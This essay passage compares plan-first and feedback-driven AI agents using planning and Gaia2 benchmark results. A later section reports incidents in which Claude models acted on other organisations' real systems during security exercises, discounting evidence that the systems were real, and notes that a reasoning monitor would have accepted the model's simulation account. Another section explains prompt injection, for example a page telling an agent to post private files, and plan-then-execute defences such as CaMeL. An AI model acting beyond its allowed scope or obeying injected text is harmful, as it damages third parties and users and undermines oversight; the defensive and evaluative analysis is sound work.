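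Further experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that much of the gap between step-by-step and plan-first agents has a cause other than feedback. They first gave six plan-first models the actual data before the models planned. This changed the average score by only 0.2 points, so the step-by-step agents were not ahead simply because they had seen the data.

Next, each model built its workflow one piece at a time, and a checking program rejected pieces that did not fit. The models still saw no data or results, but scores rose by about 10 points on average across the six models. One small model got worse.

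Finally, each model saw the results of running its finished workflows and could rewrite each one in full, up to three times. All eight models improved, by about 6 points on average. The improvement was just as large on data not used in the feedback, so the models had fixed the workflows rather than just fitted them to the test runs.

Most of that last gain came from repairing workflows that could not run as first written, typically because they passed the wrong kind of value to a tool or referred to a result that did not exist. In the three models that Liu and colleagues examined closely, these repairs accounted for 93% of the gain, and error messages from a checker that did not run the workflows were enough to recover about three-quarters of it.

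These are mistakes in the plan, and a program can find them before anything happens, as it can in a STRIPS plan. A step-by-step agent makes the same mistakes, but it reads the error message and tries again. Part of the apparent need to watch the world is therefore a need to check one's own work. About 6% of Claude Opus 5's runs with reasoning still produced nothing the testers could score. If those runs had scored as well as the rest, its plan-first result would have been about 64%, which would roughly halve the remaining gap.

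### Planning well with no feedback

If better plans close part of the gap, a good enough planner might not need feedback. Language models have become much better at planning. Corrêa and colleagues tested them on 360 new problems from eight domains of the 2023 planning competition, with no tools and no chance to try anything out. Each model received a formal description of the actions, the starting state and the goal, and had to write a full plan, which a separate program checked.

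GPT-3.5 solved none of the problems and GPT-4.1 solved 20. GPT-5 solved 205, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the 234 solved by the best classical planner in the comparison. Some plans had several hundred steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729.

Plans of that length are impressive because a single wrong step spoils them. A model that got each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would complete a 200-step plan without error only about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). To succeed half the time, it would need to get about 99.7% of steps right.

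The models' performance varied by domain. In a domain about making sandwiches for children, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 problems and the classical planner solved 23. In a domain about planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and the classical planner solved 31. Gemini also failed 9 of the 45 problems about carrying passengers in a lift, all of which the classical planners solved.

Some of this skill could come from memory, because blocks and warehouse puzzles are common in the models' training data. Corrêa and colleagues therefore replaced every name with a random string. GPT-5 then solved 152 problems instead of 205, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 instead of 245. In its written reasoning, Gemini often identified the blocks and warehouse puzzles from their structure alone. On four domains that it never identified, it solved only seven fewer problems in total, so recognising old puzzles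 does not explain most of its success.

A language model can return a faulty plan with no sign that anything is wrong, whereas a classical planner returns only plans that work in its model. A language model's plan therefore needs checking before use, even if nothing unexpected happens in the world. The checker in this test discarded the bad plans, but an agent could send them back for repair.

The test also kept to the assumptions of classical planning, which the bot on GitHub breaks. However well an agent plans, it can't know who has contributed most to a project until it opens the page. Better planning reduces the need to revise plans because of mistakes in them, but agents will still need to revise because of missing information or other people's actions.

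### Messages that arrive during the task

In September 2025 Meta released Gaia2, a set of tests that includes other people's actions, along with *ARE* (2025), its software for building simulated worlds. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated phone with twelve apps, including email, a calendar, shopping and taxis. Friends reply, appointments change and spam arrives while the agent is working. The clock also keeps running while the model is thinking, so a slow model may miss the moment to act.

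Jung and colleagues trace one of these tasks, in which the agent prepares a party. It puts four products in a shopping cart, creates a calendar event, asks a friend, Kaida, to confirm, and reports to the user. One second later Kaida replies that she wants only items under $13 and a date on Saturday. As a distraction, an email from someone else repeats the request. The agent has to remove three products, move the party, and check out. Claude Sonnet 5 did all this, starting about 33 seconds after the reply, but only 3 of the 15 tested combinations of model and harness passed.

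Agents of this kind learn of events only between steps. In another task, three messages came in while the model was reasoning about an earlier one. Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for its models, queued them and passed them to the model together when its next tool call finished, about seven seconds later. Like Shakey's executive, the agent cannot respond in the middle of an action, although a delay of a few seconds rarely matters on a phone.

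Gaia2 groups its tasks by the ability they mainly test. Execution tasks need a long series of changes in a world that stays put, Adaptability tasks need a response to events, and Time tasks need actions at the right moment, such as ordering a cab if nobody has answered within three minutes. These are the results of Froger and colleagues for some of the 2025 models:

| Model | Execution | Adaptability | Time |
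|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 31.9% | 19.2% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 52.7% | 30.2% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 69.2% | 40.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9% | 38.1% | 8.1% |

The more GPT-5 reasoned, the better it did on the first two kinds of task and the worse it did on the third. To test whether the problem was speed or understanding, Froger and colleagues reran the Time tasks with thinking that took no simulated time. GPT-5 with high reasoning rose from 0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet from 8.1% to 26.7%. Slowness therefore explains much of the failure, though GPT-5 still failed about two-thirds of the tasks. Froger and colleagues suggest that agents should think briefly about routine steps and at length only when it matters, which is close to Bratman's advice about deliberation.

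GPT-5 with high reasoning leads Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* with an overall score of 42.1%, and no entry is newer than September 2025. In results that Jung and colleagues published in October 2026, the best combination, Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, passed 62.8% of the tasks. The two totals are not comparable because Meta's average includes two extra groups of tasks, one with added noise and one in which the agent works through other agents. On the five groups that both evaluations used, GPT-5 averaged about 48%.

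Most of the progress was in skills other than adapting. Jung and colleagues' best score on Time tasks was 34.4%, against 8.5% for the best 2025 model on the leaderboard. Their best Adaptability score was 37.5%, slightly below the 42.1% that Claude 4 Sonnet with reasoning had reached a year earlier. The harnesses differed, and the newer tests did not include the strongest models of late 2026, so this comparison does not show that models have stopped improving. In both sets of results, though, agents did far better when the environment stayed still while they worked.

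An agent can revise its plan and still score low on Adaptability, because a task counts as passed only if every required change is correct. The party task required 14 changes, so an agent could respond sensibly to Kaida and still fail on a detail. Human testers could solve every task, but they took longer than the models.

### Reading the evidence and carrying on

An agent can read every result and still fail to act on what it reads. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models acted on other organisations' real computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected. Anthropic concluded that the models had given too little weight to signs that the systems were real.

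The clearest evidence comes from the longest run Anthropic describes, in which Claude Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions. Anthropic showed each result from that run separately to fresh copies of the same model, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled results that way in its written reasoning only three times, or about 1%. It described most of the others as part of a simulation and did not raise the question for the rest.

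Anthropic stopped at many points in the record of the run and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had settled on its approach, it acknowledged this possibility in as many as 88% of its answers. By about the 250th action, it did so in only about 15%.

In another experiment, Anthropic strengthened the signs that the target was real just before an important decision and let the model continue. Statements that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about 45% of the time either way. One line stating outright that the system was on the public internet stopped it from taking that route, although in 22% of the re-runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

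The effect of reminding the model which systems the exercise covered faded quickly. The model stopped in 90% of the re-runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 40% when three more steps came after the reminder, and in none without a reminder. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which a model's own recent activity makes it more likely to continue in the same direction.

These experiments restart a run in the middle, with another model inventing some of the results and other models grading the answers, so the exact percentages are uncertain. It is clearer that the agents made each new piece of evidence fit the decisions they had already made, as Agre did when he took a wrong turn on the way to his friend's house. Bratman wanted agents to have some resistance to reconsidering, but these agents resisted so strongly that good evidence could not change their minds.

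Some models behaved this way less than others. In one of the other incidents, a research model eventually concluded that its surroundings were real and stopped, although in most re-runs it carried on. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic does not know how well those results apply to real systems.

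One possible remedy, given the 79% figure, is to have a separate reader judge the evidence without the agent's history. How well this works depends on what that reader sees. Anthropic found that one kind of monitor, which read the model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's account of a simulation. The fresh copies did better when given only the results.

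### Why some designers want a fixed plan

Reading results is also risky, because strangers write much of what an agent reads. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read. For example, a GitHub contributor's page might include a sentence telling any AI agent to open the user's private files and post them. A step-by-step agent is exposed at every step, because the hidden instruction becomes part of the text the model uses to choose its next action.

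One defence, which security researchers call plan-then-execute, is to choose the steps before the agent reads any outside content. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes a strict form of it, CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. One model plans without seeing what the tools return, while a second, quarantined model reads the unsafe text but makes no decisions. In the GitHub example, the planner would write the four steps from the user's request alone. The quarantined model would read the list and return a name, and nothing on the page could add a step that opens private files.

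This protects the choice of actions but does not ensure that the information is true. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* separates attacks that give an agent a different task from attacks that feed it false answers while it does the right one. If a contributor's page falsely claims first place, the quarantined model may return the wrong name, and the fixed plan will lead the agent to follow the wrong account. The harm is limited to what the plan allows, so it is small if the agent only follows an account and large if it pays an invoice.

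An agent whose plan is complete before any data arrives can no longer respond to surprises that the planner did not foresee, such as the bot with no Follow button. AgentOrch gives a rough idea of how many more tasks might fail as a result. Its workflows were also complete before any data arrived, and they scored 8.5 points below step-by-step work for the best model and more than 40 below for some others. Those workflows had no defences against hostile text, so the figures measure the effect of planning early, not of any particular security design. They also come from routine office procedures, which suit fixed plans. On websites, where Erdogan and colleagues gained about 10 points by replanning, the agent usually has to learn something from the page before it can choose the next step.

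The conflict is sharp in Kaida's party, where the agent can pass only by changing its plan because of one message and ignoring another that asks for the same thing. A rule against acting on incoming text would block both. A planner that never reads messages could still write "ask Kaida for a price limit and a date, then remove anything more expensive and move the party". That plan would work for the reply she sent, but it would have had no step for handling a request to hold the party at her own house.

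Some kinds of feedback are safer than others. The checker in AgentOrch reported errors in the workflow before it ran, so a planner could use those reports without reading any outside text. The reports recovered about three-quarters of the gain from feedback in three fairly small models, so a secure agent might keep much of the benefit of revising its plan. The harness could also send the planner a fixed message when a step fails. An attacker could still cause the failure and so influence when the agent replans, but could not write the new plan.
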